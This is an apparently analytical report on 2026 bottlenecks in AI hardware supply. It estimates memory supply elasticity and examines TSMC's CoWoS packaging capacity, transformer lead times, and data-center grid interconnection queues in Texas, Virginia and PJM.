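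Estimating an elasticity requires an estimate of how many bits makers would have shipped at the old price. SK Hynix's forecasts give a rough idea. In October 2025, before most of the surge, it expected DRAM demand to grow by more than 20% in 2026. By July 2026 it expected growth in the mid-20s (DolphinResearch 2026, *SK hynix (Trans)*). These are forecasts of demand, but makers were selling everything they produced, so customers could buy only as many extra bits as makers could supply. If growth was 25% instead of 20%, makers shipped about 4% more bits than SK Hynix had expected (1.25 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 1.04).

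The DDR5 price overstates the average rise, because other kinds of DRAM went up less. Counterpoint's revenue figures allow a broader estimate. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, or 4.69 times as high. If bits had grown by 25% over the same period, the average price per bit was 4.69 ÷ 1.25 = 3.75 times its earlier level, a rise of 275%. That gives

supply elasticity ≈ 4% ÷ 275% ≈ 0.015

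Even if higher prices had caused all of the 25% growth, the elasticity would be only 0.09. Using logarithms, which handle changes this large better than simple percentages, the two estimates are about 0.03 and 0.17. The lower estimate is closer to the truth, since makers had planned most of the growth before prices rose sharply. But it is still rough, because part of the 4% may be ordinary forecast error, and because makers can ship more bits without adding capacity by moving wafers from HBM to ordinary memory.

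SK Hynix's quarterly results support the same conclusion. Alpha Spread has the company's figures for the third quarter of 2025, before the surge, which are useful to compare with those for 2026.

| Quarter | Bits shipped, compared with previous quarter | Average DRAM price, compared with previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | Up by a high single-digit percentage | Up by a mid-single-digit percentage |
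| Q2 2026 | Up by a high single-digit percentage | Up about 30% |
| Q3 2026 | Up about 10% | Up by a high-20s percentage |

Prices rose several times faster in 2026, yet shipments grew at about the same rate. In July SK Hynix forecast that shipments would grow about 10% in the third quarter, and they did. Shipments were due to grow by around 25% in the fourth quarter, but SK Hynix had prepared most of that increase long before, by building M15X and moving lines to a newer process. Starting M15X early was probably its main response to the shortage.

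Flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, went through a similar surge. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reports that revenue rose by around 400% in the year to the third quarter, while bits shipped rose by 14%. These figures imply that the average price per bit rose by about 340%. Even if the price rise had caused all the additional output, the supply elasticity would be 0.04.

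Long contracts make DRAM supply look slightly more elastic than it is. Customers buy nearly half of their volume under agreements with price ceilings, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Without the ceilings, average prices would probably have risen further for the same number of bits.

The test is of very little use for HBM itself, because makers and customers had settled most of the 2026 prices in 2025. Counterpoint found that HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while revenue from DDR memory rose by 500%. More stacks and the move to the more expensive HBM4 both contributed to HBM's growth, so the revenue figure doesn't show how many more stacks a higher price would have brought. The effect of higher HBM prices will only start to show in 2027, under the new contracts.

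SK Hynix expects the amount of DRAM customers can buy to grow by a mid-20s percentage again in 2027. Since it doesn't expect growth to speed up even after more than a year of soaring prices, the short run for memory seems to last at least two years.

### Choosing between HBM and ordinary memory

About three-quarters of DRAM wafers still become ordinary memory, so makers could in principle produce much more HBM by switching wafers to it. Until late 2025, they had good reason to do so because HBM was more profitable. It made up only about 20% of SK Hynix's DRAM shipments in October 2025 but an estimated half or more of the company's operating profit, according to Asia Business Daily.

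Then ordinary memory became so expensive that the incentive disappeared. If a bit of HBM takes *k* times the wafer area of an ordinary bit, a wafer of HBM earns more revenue only when

price per bit of HBM > *k* × price per bit of ordinary memory

MS Hwang, a research director at Counterpoint, put the price of DRAM in October 2026 at about $2 per gigabit, up from 20 to 30 cents, with HBM4 heading toward $4. HBM4 takes three to four times the wafer area per gigabit, so it would have to sell for $6–8 to bring in as much revenue per wafer as ordinary memory. At $4, it brings in only half to two-thirds as much, and the maker also has to pay for stacking. The comparison is rough because the $2 average already includes some HBM.

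Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that profit margins on ordinary memory had come close to or passed those on contracted HBM, and that customers who wanted additional HBM would probably have to pay more than the contract price. SK Hynix kept expanding HBM anyway, saying it weighed long-term customer relationships and the predictability of demand as well as the current price.

Li (2026) observed in *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* that the high price of DDR5 strengthened SK Hynix's bargaining position in the negotiations for 2027. By October the company expected the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary memory to narrow significantly under the new contracts. AI companies will therefore pay more for HBM in 2027, but part of the increase will only stop makers from moving wafers to ordinary memory.

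AI companies need ordinary memory too. Each Vera CPU in a Rubin rack comes with 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as the previous generation. AI data centers are also installing more CPUs. Counterpoint found that they now have one for every two AI processors, up from one for every four. When a memory maker moves wafers to HBM, some of the ordinary memory it gives up would have gone into the same data centers.

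### Memory from phones and PCs

Falling sales of phones and PCs free memory, as well as some of the N3 logic wafers that phone makers use. Chiam and colleagues calculated how many bits of memory would be freed if consumer shipments fell by 10%, 25% or 50%. They noted that a 25% fall would free bits equal to nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026. But memory makers can't replace ordinary bits with HBM bits one for one, because the same wafer area yields only a third to a quarter as many bits of HBM. The last column of the table adjusts for this.

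| Fall in consumer shipments | Bits freed (billion gigabits) | Share of total DRAM demand in 2026 | If makers used the wafers for HBM, share of HBM demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 | about 3% | about 8–11% |
| 25% | 27.7 | about 7% | about 20–27% |
| 50% | 55.4 | about 14% | about 40–53% |

Even these figures are upper limits, because makers would also need enough equipment to stack the additional dies and would have to choose HBM over ordinary server memory, which was more profitable in 2026.

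Chiam and colleagues expected consumer shipments to fall by 10–15% and believed that Samsung had already planned for this. TechRadar reports a larger fall, with phone and PC shipments down about 20% by the third quarter. Over a full year, a 20% fall would free about 22 billion gigabits, or 5–6% of DRAM demand, but only the part that makers hadn't planned for would add to supply. Prices kept rising, so the freed memory was not enough to end the shortage.

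### When suppliers expect the shortage to ease

In October 2025 SK Hynix expected HBM to stay scarce through 2027. A year later it expected shortages across the whole memory market to last through 2030, because advanced manufacturing was getting harder and plants take time to build.

SK Hynix benefits if customers believe this forecast, because those who expect a shortage until 2030 are more willing to sign five-year contracts and pay deposits. The demand it reports, more than twice supply, may also include double bookings like those after the pandemic. Investors were less confident than the company. Its shares jumped 11% on the October results but were still worth about half their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow.

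Counterpoint's 2028 date for the main new fabs is easier to rely on because it depends on construction schedules, not on how much memory AI companies will want in 2030. New fabs take time to ramp up production, so these probably won't add much supply before late 2028 or 2029.

Prices may stop rising well before that. TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, more slowly than before. It attributed the slowdown partly to growing supply, but also to the price ceilings and to phone and PC makers that could barely absorb further increases. In November it expected the rises to pick up again in early 2027, while the chairman of Transcend, which sells memory modules, thought prices would level off. A slump in AI spending would ease the shortage sooner than any new fab could. SK Hynix could then leave its new buildings empty, and the capacity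 would arrive later than its customers now expect.

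## Advanced packaging

TSMC joins the logic and memory of most AI processors with CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. A packaging line takes one to two years from decision to finished output, much less than a fab or a memory plant. TSMC has roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity every year since 2023, but capacity was still short in September 2026, as Chen reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026).

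### From interposer to finished package

An AI processor exchanges so much data with its memory that the wiring on an ordinary circuit board can't carry it. In CoWoS, the processor and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon whose short, dense wires connect them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

To make interposers, engineers etch narrow holes into a blank wafer and fill them with copper, so that power and signals can pass through the silicon. They then print several layers of wiring on top. The wires are much coarser than those on a leading-edge chip, so this step doesn't need EUV machines.

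Engineers test the logic dies and memory stacks before assembly, because one bad part can ruin the whole package. Machines then place the good ones on the interposer wafer, each on thousands of tiny solder bumps. Heat melts the solder and bonds the parts to the wafer. Resin then fills the gaps and holds everything in place.

Next, the engineers grind down the back of the wafer until the copper shows, add larger solder bumps there, and saw the wafer into modules. They mount each module on a substrate, a laminated board whose wiring spreads the module's closely spaced connections far enough apart for a server board. They then add a lid and test the finished processor. Nvidia's Blackwell processors use a variant, CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges set in resin replace the single large piece of silicon.

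When a package fails at the end of assembly, its memory, the most expensive part, is lost too. TSMC loses few packages this way because its CoWoS yields have passed 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). Better yields therefore can't increase supply much, since even perfect packaging would produce only about 2% more processors.

### Bigger packages, fewer per wafer

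Analysts measure CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers per month, but this is not a good guide to the number of processors because interposers are growing quickly. TSMC describes their size in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area that a standard lithography machine can print at once (26 by 33 millimeters). According to 张, Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC was producing five-reticle packages in volume and developing nine- and fourteen-reticle versions.

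The table shows roughly how many square interposers fit on a twelve-inch wafer, if the outer 3 millimeters are unusable.

| Interposer size | Interposers per wafer | Wafers needed for a million processors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 17 | 59,000 |
| 5 reticles | 12 | 83,000 |
| 9 reticles | 5 | 200,000 |
| 14 reticles | 3 | 333,000 |

Suppose TSMC raises its capacity from 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000, a 54% increase, while the typical interposer grows from 3.3 reticles to five. Monthly output then rises only 9%, from about 2.2 million processors to 2.4 million. But each new processor has room for more logic and memory. Total interposer area rises about 65%, and computing power probably rises with it. Growth in wafer capacity therefore greatly overstates growth in the number of processors, but it is a fairly good guide to growth in computing power.

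It becomes a worse guide as packages get even larger, because big squares fit badly on a round wafer. A wafer can hold twelve five-reticle interposers, which use 60 reticles of its area, but only five nine-reticle interposers, which use 45.

### Capacity from 2023 to 2028

TSMC doesn't publish its monthly CoWoS capacity. The figures below are estimates from analysts and supply-chain companies, and those for 2027 and 2028 are reported plans.

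| End of year | Wafers per month | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 14,000 | |
| 2024 | about 35,000 | 2.5 times |
| 2025 | 70,000–80,000 | about 2.1 times |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | about 1.7 times |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | at least 1.5 times |
| 2028 | about 260,000 | up to 1.3 times |

The range for 2026 comes from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). Capacity grew about ninefold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, slightly more than doubling each year on average, though growth slowed every year.

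In May 2026 TSMC forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or at least 19-fold in all. We can use this forecast to check the capacity estimates. If capacity reaches 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, that growth rate implies it was below about 11,000 in 2022. An estimate of 14,000 for the end of 2023 fits that reasonably well.

TSMC's planned CoWoS capacity is less certain. 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese report based on supply-chain sources, gives 200,000 wafers a month as a low target for 2027 and says optimists expect 240,000–260,000 by the end of that year. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes a Taiwanese news report, gives 260,000 as the plan for 2028. The reports differ by up to a year on when TSMC will reach about the same capacity.

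Other packaging companies were expected to add 50,000–60,000 wafers a month in 2026. With TSMC's lines, this would bring the industry's total to 170,000–200,000 a month.

### Why packaging can expand faster than wafer production

Packaging lines are much cheaper than leading-edge fabs. TSMC set aside 70–80% of its 2026 capital budget ($42–51 billion) for advanced wafer processes, and 10–20% ($6–13 billion) for packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items combined. It was therefore expanding its packaging capacity by about 70% while spending at most $13 billion a year on it.

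Packaging equipment also arrives sooner than EUV machines. In July 2026, it took at least seven to nine months to deliver (Chen 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). Chipmakers were already ordering EUV machines for 2028. Several companies make packaging equipment, and some feared that they would have to cut prices to win TSMC's orders.

TSMC can also save time on buildings. In 2024 it bought a former display factory in Tainan from the panel maker Innolux to convert into a packaging plant, so the shell and utilities were already in place. When it builds from scratch, crews work in shifts around the clock. Adding capacity takes about a year if a building is ready, with eight months for equipment delivery and a few more for installation and qualification. Two years is more realistic if TSMC has to construct the building first.

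TSMC raised its packaging target for the end of 2026 from 110,000 wafers a month to more than 130,000, according to the supply-chain sources. This increase of at least 18% shows how far packaging can respond. ASML, by comparison, raised its 2026 plan for standard EUV machines by only 8%.

The 18% can't be turned into a supply elasticity, because TSMC was responding to its customers' orders and there is no matching price rise to divide by. Reports that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by as much as 20% didn't appear until October 2026, and TSMC hadn't confirmed them (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relays them). Such an increase would do little to reduce demand. Memory and logic make up more than three-quarters of spending on AI chip components, so 20% more for packaging would raise the total by less than 5%.

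### Outside packaging companies

TSMC can also pass work to companies that specialize in packaging and testing. The largest for AI chips are Taiwan's ASE, with its subsidiary SPIL, and the American company Amkor. Chiam and colleagues report that when Nvidia expected export licenses to sell its H200 in China, it went to Amkor to package those chips. The H200 was already an established product, and Amkor had experience with this kind of packaging.

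This source of quick supply was running out by mid-2026. At ASE's shareholder meeting in June, its chief operating officer, Tien Wu, said that customers had suddenly used up all the capacity the company had built over the past few years, according to DIGITIMES's *日月光吳田玉：AI一口氣塞爆產能 鬆口封測漲價有3層考量* (2026). CNA's *台積電CoWoS供不應求 封測台廠、英特爾受惠訂單外溢* (2026) reports that a month later orders were spilling over to Powertech and KYEC, two other Taiwanese companies. By October the orders had reached second-tier firms such as Greatek.

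Some of these companies can take over simpler packaging work, leaving the larger firms more capacity for AI processors. But once their lines are full, they have to order new machines too, often from the same suppliers as TSMC.

### What still slows packaging down

In July, equipment suppliers were waiting for TSMC to divide its 2027 orders and worried that they could not deliver on time once it did. In October, the wait for equipment was reportedly about eight months, so a machine ordered that month would arrive in June 2027 and might start useful production in the autumn. Slow deliveries were also making customers wait longer for packaging, according to 三立新聞網's *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成？* (2026).

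Substrates are another constraint. Their core contains T-glass, a cloth woven from glass fiber that expands very little when heated. Silicon also expands little, and if the substrate under it expands much more, the package bends and its solder joints can crack. Larger packages need larger substrates and therefore more T-glass, most of which comes from one Japanese company, Nittobo.

Nvidia noticed the coming shortage early and reserved large amounts of T-glass and substrates along with its wafers and CoWoS capacity, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026). Google and others secured some components too late, and the resulting shortages held back their products. A company can therefore have enough wafers and packaging slots and still be unable to finish its processors.

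Very large packages are also harder to make without defects, for the same reason as taller HBM stacks. If each part has a 99.8% chance of bonding correctly, 98% of ten-part packages work, compared with 96% of twenty-part packages. The larger package also has more memory, so each failure wastes more. These percentages assume that defects are independent, which is rarely true because a bent interposer can spoil many joints at once. Wei said in October that yields on TSMC's five-reticle packages were very good, but the nine- and fourteen-reticle versions have yet to reach volume production.

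### Was packaging easing or getting tighter in 2026?

Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that CoWoS was "tight but easing" and that wafers had become the main limit on AI chips. In January, TSMC's management had also called its wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's summary and transcript of that month's earnings call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. But in July Wei said that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) describes the same shortage.

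As a partial explanation, Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around its supply of N3 wafers, because extra packaging lines would have nothing to package. Suppose customers want 150 processors, but TSMC has wafers for only 100 and so builds packaging for 100. Packaging is tight, because customers who ask for more can't get it, but packaging for another 20 processors wouldn't increase output without more wafers.

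TSMC's plans for 2027 are consistent with this. If total N3 output stayed flat, AI's growing share of it would give AI companies 43% more N3 wafers in 2027. If output grows by 10–15%, they will get 58–65% more. TrendForce reports that TSMC plans to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% by 2027, a similar increase. The comparison is rough because it sets a year's wafer output against packaging capacity at a point in time, and not every AI chip uses N3.

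But the simplest reading of Wei's July comments is that packaging had become tighter than wafer supply for at least some customers. He welcomed Intel as a competitor in packaging because it would let customers package more of TSMC's wafers, which would help TSMC's wafer business. That makes sense only if TSMC had, or could make, more wafers than its own packaging lines could handle. Wei was answering a question about a rival, however, and had some reason to sound relaxed about it.

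This may have happened because TSMC got more N3 wafers out of its existing fabs than it expected. In the example, if TSMC becomes able to make wafers for 115 processors but still has packaging for only 100, packaging from Intel for another 15 does raise output. TSMC's decision to raise its own target from 110,000 to 130,000 wafers a month would also make sense in that case. We can't be sure without knowing how many wafers were waiting for packaging.

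So Chiam and colleagues could have been right in March and Wei in July, but the easing was slow to arrive. Investors quoted by TrendForce in June expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026, which would still leave a shortage. CoWoS was still in short supply in September, and in October there were reports of longer waits and a possible price rise.

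### Intel's EMIB and panel-level packaging

Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB) replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges, set into the substrate only where neighboring dies need to exchange data. This uses much less silicon, and the package can grow without being limited by the size of an interposer that can be cut from a round wafer. Intel has used EMIB in its own products since 2017. In 2025 it announced EMIB-T, which adds vertical connections through the bridges to supply power more directly to parts such as HBM4.

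Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU programs were adopting EMIB to different degrees by March 2026, according to Chiam and colleagues. Intel can also offer packaging in the United States. But customers have to design a processor's package for EMIB, and companies finalize most chip designs one to three years in advance, according to TrendForce. A company that switched in mid-2026 would get its first EMIB processors between mid-2027 and mid-2029, unless it had already begun the design work. EMIB relieves the shortage of interposer capacity but not the shortage of T-glass, because it also needs large, complex substrates.

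TSMC is developing a different way around the limits of round wafers, called CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate), which uses a rectangular panel instead. A square panel 300 millimeters on each side has 27% more area than a twelve-inch wafer but can hold 80% more nine-reticle interposers (nine instead of five). The gain is smaller for five-reticle interposers, with sixteen instead of twelve. Wei presents CoPoS mainly as a way to keep costs down as packages grow.

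TSMC set up a research line for CoPoS in 2025 at its subsidiary VisEra and planned pilot production for mid-2027. In July 2026 Wei said the work needed about another year to mature, which is consistent with that date. TrendForce expects Nvidia's Feynman generation to be the first to use CoPoS, with full production between 2028 and 2029 in Chiayi, Taiwan, and in Arizona. In October 2026 Powertech was closer to mass-producing its own form of panel-level packaging, but investors were still waiting to see its yields.

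## Connecting a data center to the grid

A data center takes much less time to build than the power lines that supply it. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US Department of Energy, gives six to twelve months for designing and building a data center and five to ten years for transmission projects. A few years earlier, a veteran developer cited in the report could get electricity almost anywhere in the country within a year. By 2025, grid upgrades and connection could take five to seven years or more.

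Grid operators measure supply and demand in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), enough to run about half a million AI chips.

### Supply waiting and demand waiting

Projects wait to connect to the grid in two queues, which people often confuse. The generator queue holds proposed power plants and batteries that would supply electricity, and the large-load queue holds data centers, factories and other big customers that would draw it. The figure of roughly 2,000 GW often reported for the United States refers to the generator queue, so it doesn't measure demand from data centers.

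When a power plant asks to connect to the grid, engineers check whether the lines can carry its output away. For a data center's request, they check whether the lines can bring enough power to the site and what would happen if the whole load suddenly disappeared. In Virginia, brief grid disturbances have caused data centers to switch to backup power, leaving power plants producing more electricity than customers were using.

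Generators have long gone through a standard process to connect to the grid, but utilities have mostly handled large loads one at a time. This worked while there were few large loads. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had a system designed for 40 to 50 large projects. It received 225 new requests in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*.

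A data center depends on both queues because it needs its own connection and the region needs enough power plants to serve it and everyone else. A shortage of generation can delay a data center even if the local lines have spare capacity.

### From application to energization

The durations below are rough, and several of the steps overlap.

| Step | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Application | Weeks to a few months |
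| Grid studies | Three months to more than a year |
| Agreement on costs and deposits | A few months |
| Delivery of large transformers and circuit breakers | Two to three years |
| Building the substation and local lines | One to three years |
| Building major transmission lines, if needed | Five to ten years |
| Final checks and energization | Five to eight months in Texas |

A developer first tells the utility where the data center will be, how much power it needs and how quickly its demand will grow. For loads of 75 MW or more, a 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, also requires the developer to show that it controls the site, pay at least $100,000 for studies and disclose any similar request it is making elsewhere in the state.

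Engineers then add the data center to a computer model of the grid and look for overloaded lines and unstable voltages. In Texas the developer also has to supply a dynamic model, a simulation of how its equipment behaves in the seconds after a disturbance. If the grid can't handle the new load, the engineers work out which lines or substations the utility has to upgrade.

When projects that affect the same lines are studied one by one, engineers may have to redo the later studies if an early project drops out. ERCOT therefore decided to study large loads together, starting with a group it calls Batch Zero. Each project in the batch will receive a yearly power allocation for 2028 to 2032 and a share of the costs, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to the Texas Senate. Projects needed a qualifying earlier study by July 10, 2026 to take part,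 so a site first considered that August was too late.

Next, the developer and the utility agree on who pays for the upgrades, and the developer posts financial security in case it backs out. For Batch Zero this is $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a one-gigawatt data center, which is only about $100 per AI chip. That may deter a land speculator with little money, but not a large AI company that wants to hold several places in the queue.

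The utility can then order equipment and build a substation, which lowers the voltage of the incoming power. A site beside a strong transmission line may need only a short connection, but a site that needs a new long-distance line has to wait while the utility finds a route, gets permits and negotiates with landowners.

Even with a finished connection, a large load can't switch on until it has been included in one of ERCOT's quarterly studies of grid stability. The study with an August 1, 2026 deadline covered loads due to switch on in the first quarter of 2027, five to eight months later. A developer that misses a deadline has to wait for the next quarter's study.

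In August 2026, ERCOT expected that study to include six loads totaling about 2.0 GW, and another 17, totaling 6.9 GW, were potentially eligible for the next one (*Batch Zero Verification and Audit*, 2026). If all 23 connected on time, Texas would add enough power for about 4.4 million AI chips by mid-2027. But their combined 8.8 GW is less than 2% of what developers had requested.

### How long the queues are

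The large-load queue at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025). By June 2026 it had reached 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers. The queue was then more than five times the highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid, which ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) gives as 85.5 GW.

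ERCOT's preliminary sorting for Batch Zero, which covered slightly more requests than the June total, gives a better idea of how advanced these projects were.

| Status in late July 2026 | Projects | Requested power |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load, which the study takes as given | 150 | 65 GW |
| Eligible, but category not yet decided | 49 | 25 GW |
| Eligible for an allocation | 127 | 114 GW |
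| Left out for lack of a dynamic model | 47 | 20 GW |
| Left out for lack of a qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW |

Almost 60% of the requested power failed to qualify, though some of the excluded projects may be serious ones that started late. The 65 GW of base load is also far more than developers had connected by March 2026. At that point, 3.9 GW of large loads were operating, out of 9.0 GW with approval to switch on, according to lli-radar, an anonymous tracker that compiles ERCOT's published slides (lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*).

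Northern Virginia has the highest concentration of data centers in the country. In September 2025 its main utility, Dominion Energy, reported about 47 GW of data-center projects, with commitments ranging from early engineering agreements to full contracts for electric service. In 2024 Dominion had told developers that projects above 100 MW might wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Its long-term plan from that year called for about 10 GW of additional capacity by 2039 to serve data centers alone, according to Powell and colleagues.

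Ireland ran into the same problem earlier. Data centers used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024, and for several years its grid operator accepted almost no new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the Irish energy regulator set rules for connecting them again, which require a new data center to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match the power it requests. This protects other customers from shortages, but the developer still has to obtain the equipment.

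The queue of American generators waiting to connect to the grid has been shrinking. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted 2,061 GW at the end of 2025, down 10% in a year and below the peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the laboratory's latest *Queued Up* study. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives a lower total of 1,919 GW for the end of June 2026, and S&P Global (2026) tracked 1,740 GW that month.

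The queue shrank in 2025 because developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that more plants are opening. Several grid operators made some progress, signing record amounts of connection agreements that year. But the median project still took well over three years to get from request to agreement, and more than five to reach operation.

Developers have responded to rising demand by proposing gas plants. Gas capacity in the queue rose 86% in 2025 to 253 GW, but only 18% of it, about 46 GW, had a draft or signed connection agreement. Those projects also need turbines.

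### Why the requested gigawatts overstate demand

A company that wants one 500-MW data center and doesn't know which utility can connect it first might apply in five places. The queues would then show 2.5 GW of demand, although the company will build only 0.5 GW. The extra applications make sense for the company because a single application could leave it waiting for years.

Other developers apply mainly to find out how much a connection would cost and how long it would take. Some hope to sell an AI company a site that already has a place in the queue. Powell and colleagues cite analysts who think there could be as many as ten requests for every data center that gets built. If that ratio held in Texas, the 474 GW would shrink to about 47 GW, which is still more than half of the state's record demand.

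Utilities allow for this in different ways. In a survey by the Electric Power Research Institute, 10 of 24 utilities included the full requested capacity in their forecasts, 8 reduced it and 6 left it out. Forecasts may therefore include data centers that are never built or omit some that are. ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April 2026 put peak demand at 368 GW in 2032, mostly because of large loads.

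Generator projects have a longer track record. Of the capacity that developers proposed between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. Even after developers signed a connection agreement, the withdrawal rate was above 40%. These shares may not hold for newer projects, because grid operators now demand larger deposits and stronger evidence that a project is real. Even so, some of the 2,061 GW in the queue will probably never be built.

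Overstated demand also slows real projects. Engineers spend months studying data centers that will never open, then have to repeat part of the work when those projects withdraw.

### Transformers and circuit breakers

A large data center needs transformers to lower transmission voltage to a level its equipment can use, and high-voltage circuit breakers to cut off the current when something goes wrong. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. The wait for transformers that connect power plants to the grid was 144 weeks. High-voltage circuit breakers also commonly took two years or more.

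Manufacturers build large transformers to order because voltages and site requirements vary. Workers wind copper coils around a core of special electrical steel, doing much of the winding by hand, then dry the insulation and test the finished unit at high voltage. To make more transformers, a manufacturer needs more trained winders, test equipment and electrical steel, which few mills make. New workers take years to become fully skilled, so a second shift adds less output than it would in a more automated factory.

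Transformer manufacturers also have reason to be cautious about expanding. American electricity demand was almost flat for more than a decade, and a new factory has to stay busy for far longer than one AI boom. When developers file several requests for the same data center, manufacturers have trouble judging how much of the demand is real, much as TSMC does with its customers' forecasts.

The rules for connecting can make the shortage worse. ERCOT planned to check a sample of Batch Zero projects by asking for documents such as purchase orders for equipment with long lead times. This is a good way to identify serious developers, but it also rewards them for ordering transformers before they know whether they will get power. Some of those transformers may sit unused at sites that don't get it.

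An AI company can shorten its wait by buying a site that already has a substation, or by buying another customer's production slot with a manufacturer. That customer then waits longer. A developer that ordered standard transformers years ago, before choosing a site, can save time without delaying anyone else, but that doesn't help a company whose need is recent.

### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in the District of Columbia and 13 states, including Virginia. It holds auctions to make sure enough capacity will be available when demand peaks. Power plant owners offer to be on call during a future year, and so do customers who can cut their consumption. PJM pays them a price per megawatt per day, on top of what the plant owners earn by selling electricity.

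In the July 2024 auction the price rose from about $29 to $270, which Energy Central's *A Freezing Summer in Valley Forge* describes as a ninefold jump. The next three auctions all ended at a price cap that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had approved.

| Auction | Year of delivery, starting in June | Price per MW-day | New capacity | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2026 | $329 | About 2,700 MW | None |
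| December 2025 | 2027 | $333 | 774 MW | About 6,500 MW |
| July 2026 | 2028 | $325 | About 525 MW | 6,831 MW |

New capacity increased in the July 2025 auction, and PJM's (2025) headline described this as supply responding to the price signal. The response then weakened, even though prices stayed high. Of the 525 MW of new capacity in the latest auction, 208 MW came from upgrades to existing plants, according to Utility Dive.

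The three auctions brought in about 4,000 MW of new capacity, or 3% of the 134,311 MW that PJM bought in July 2025. The price had risen by about 1,000% from its level before the 2024 jump. That gives

supply elasticity ≈ 3% ÷ 1,000% = 0.003

Using logarithms, the response is about 0.01, and either way it is even lower than the estimates for memory. Some of the new capacity would have come without the higher price, so the true response is smaller still. But counting only new capacity leaves out old plants that stayed open because of the price. The total capacity that PJM bought includes those plants. It was 138,318 MW in July 2026, only 3% more than a year earlier (PJM 2026), and part of the increase may reflect changes in how PJM rates each plant's reliability.

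Short notice explains much of the weak response. PJM normally holds its auctions three years ahead, but delays had cut the lead time to less than one year in July 2025 and less than two in July 2026. Hardly anyone can build a power plant that quickly without having already started. The elasticity of 0.003 is therefore a short-run figure, and the response after ten years could be many times larger. Capacity payments are also only part of a plant's income, so an eleven-fold increase in the capacity price raises total income by much less.

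Because of the cap, auction prices understate how scarce capacity has become. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) includes a simulation of the December auction without the cap, in which the price was about $530, almost 60% above the actual price. For 2028, an earlier proposal by PJM and the states would have allowed a price of about $550. The shortfalls show that scarcity got worse after July 2025, even though actual prices leveled off.

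Lifting the cap would probably have added little capacity for those years. PJM was short at the capped price, so it had already accepted essentially everything offered, and a higher price would mostly have paid the same plants more. The cap may do more harm over a longer period, because a developer deciding whether to build a plant for 2032 must consider whether regulators will hold prices down again. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* raises problems with keeping the cap but also concludes that faster queue procedures can't overcome the time needed for permits and construction.

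High capacity prices do little to discourage data centers either. At $325 per megawatt per day, a gigawatt of capacity costs about $119 million a year, or about $240 a year for each AI chip it supports. Households and ordinary businesses also pay the higher price, which is the main reason state governments wanted a cap.

### New rules for large loads

In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW. The main questions in FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000* include whether large loads should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, and whether those willing to cut their consumption when the grid is strained should have their connection studied within 60 days. Wright wanted a decision by the end of April 2026.

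In April, FERC announced that it would act in June (FERC's *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026)). On June 18, it ordered grid operators to justify their existing rules, most of which it had found inadequate, or propose better ones. It did not issue a national rule. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, argues that this approach limits the risk of lawsuits and lets each region adapt the rules to its needs. But operators still have to draft their proposals and FERC has to approve them, so a data center that applied in June 2026 gained nothing right away.

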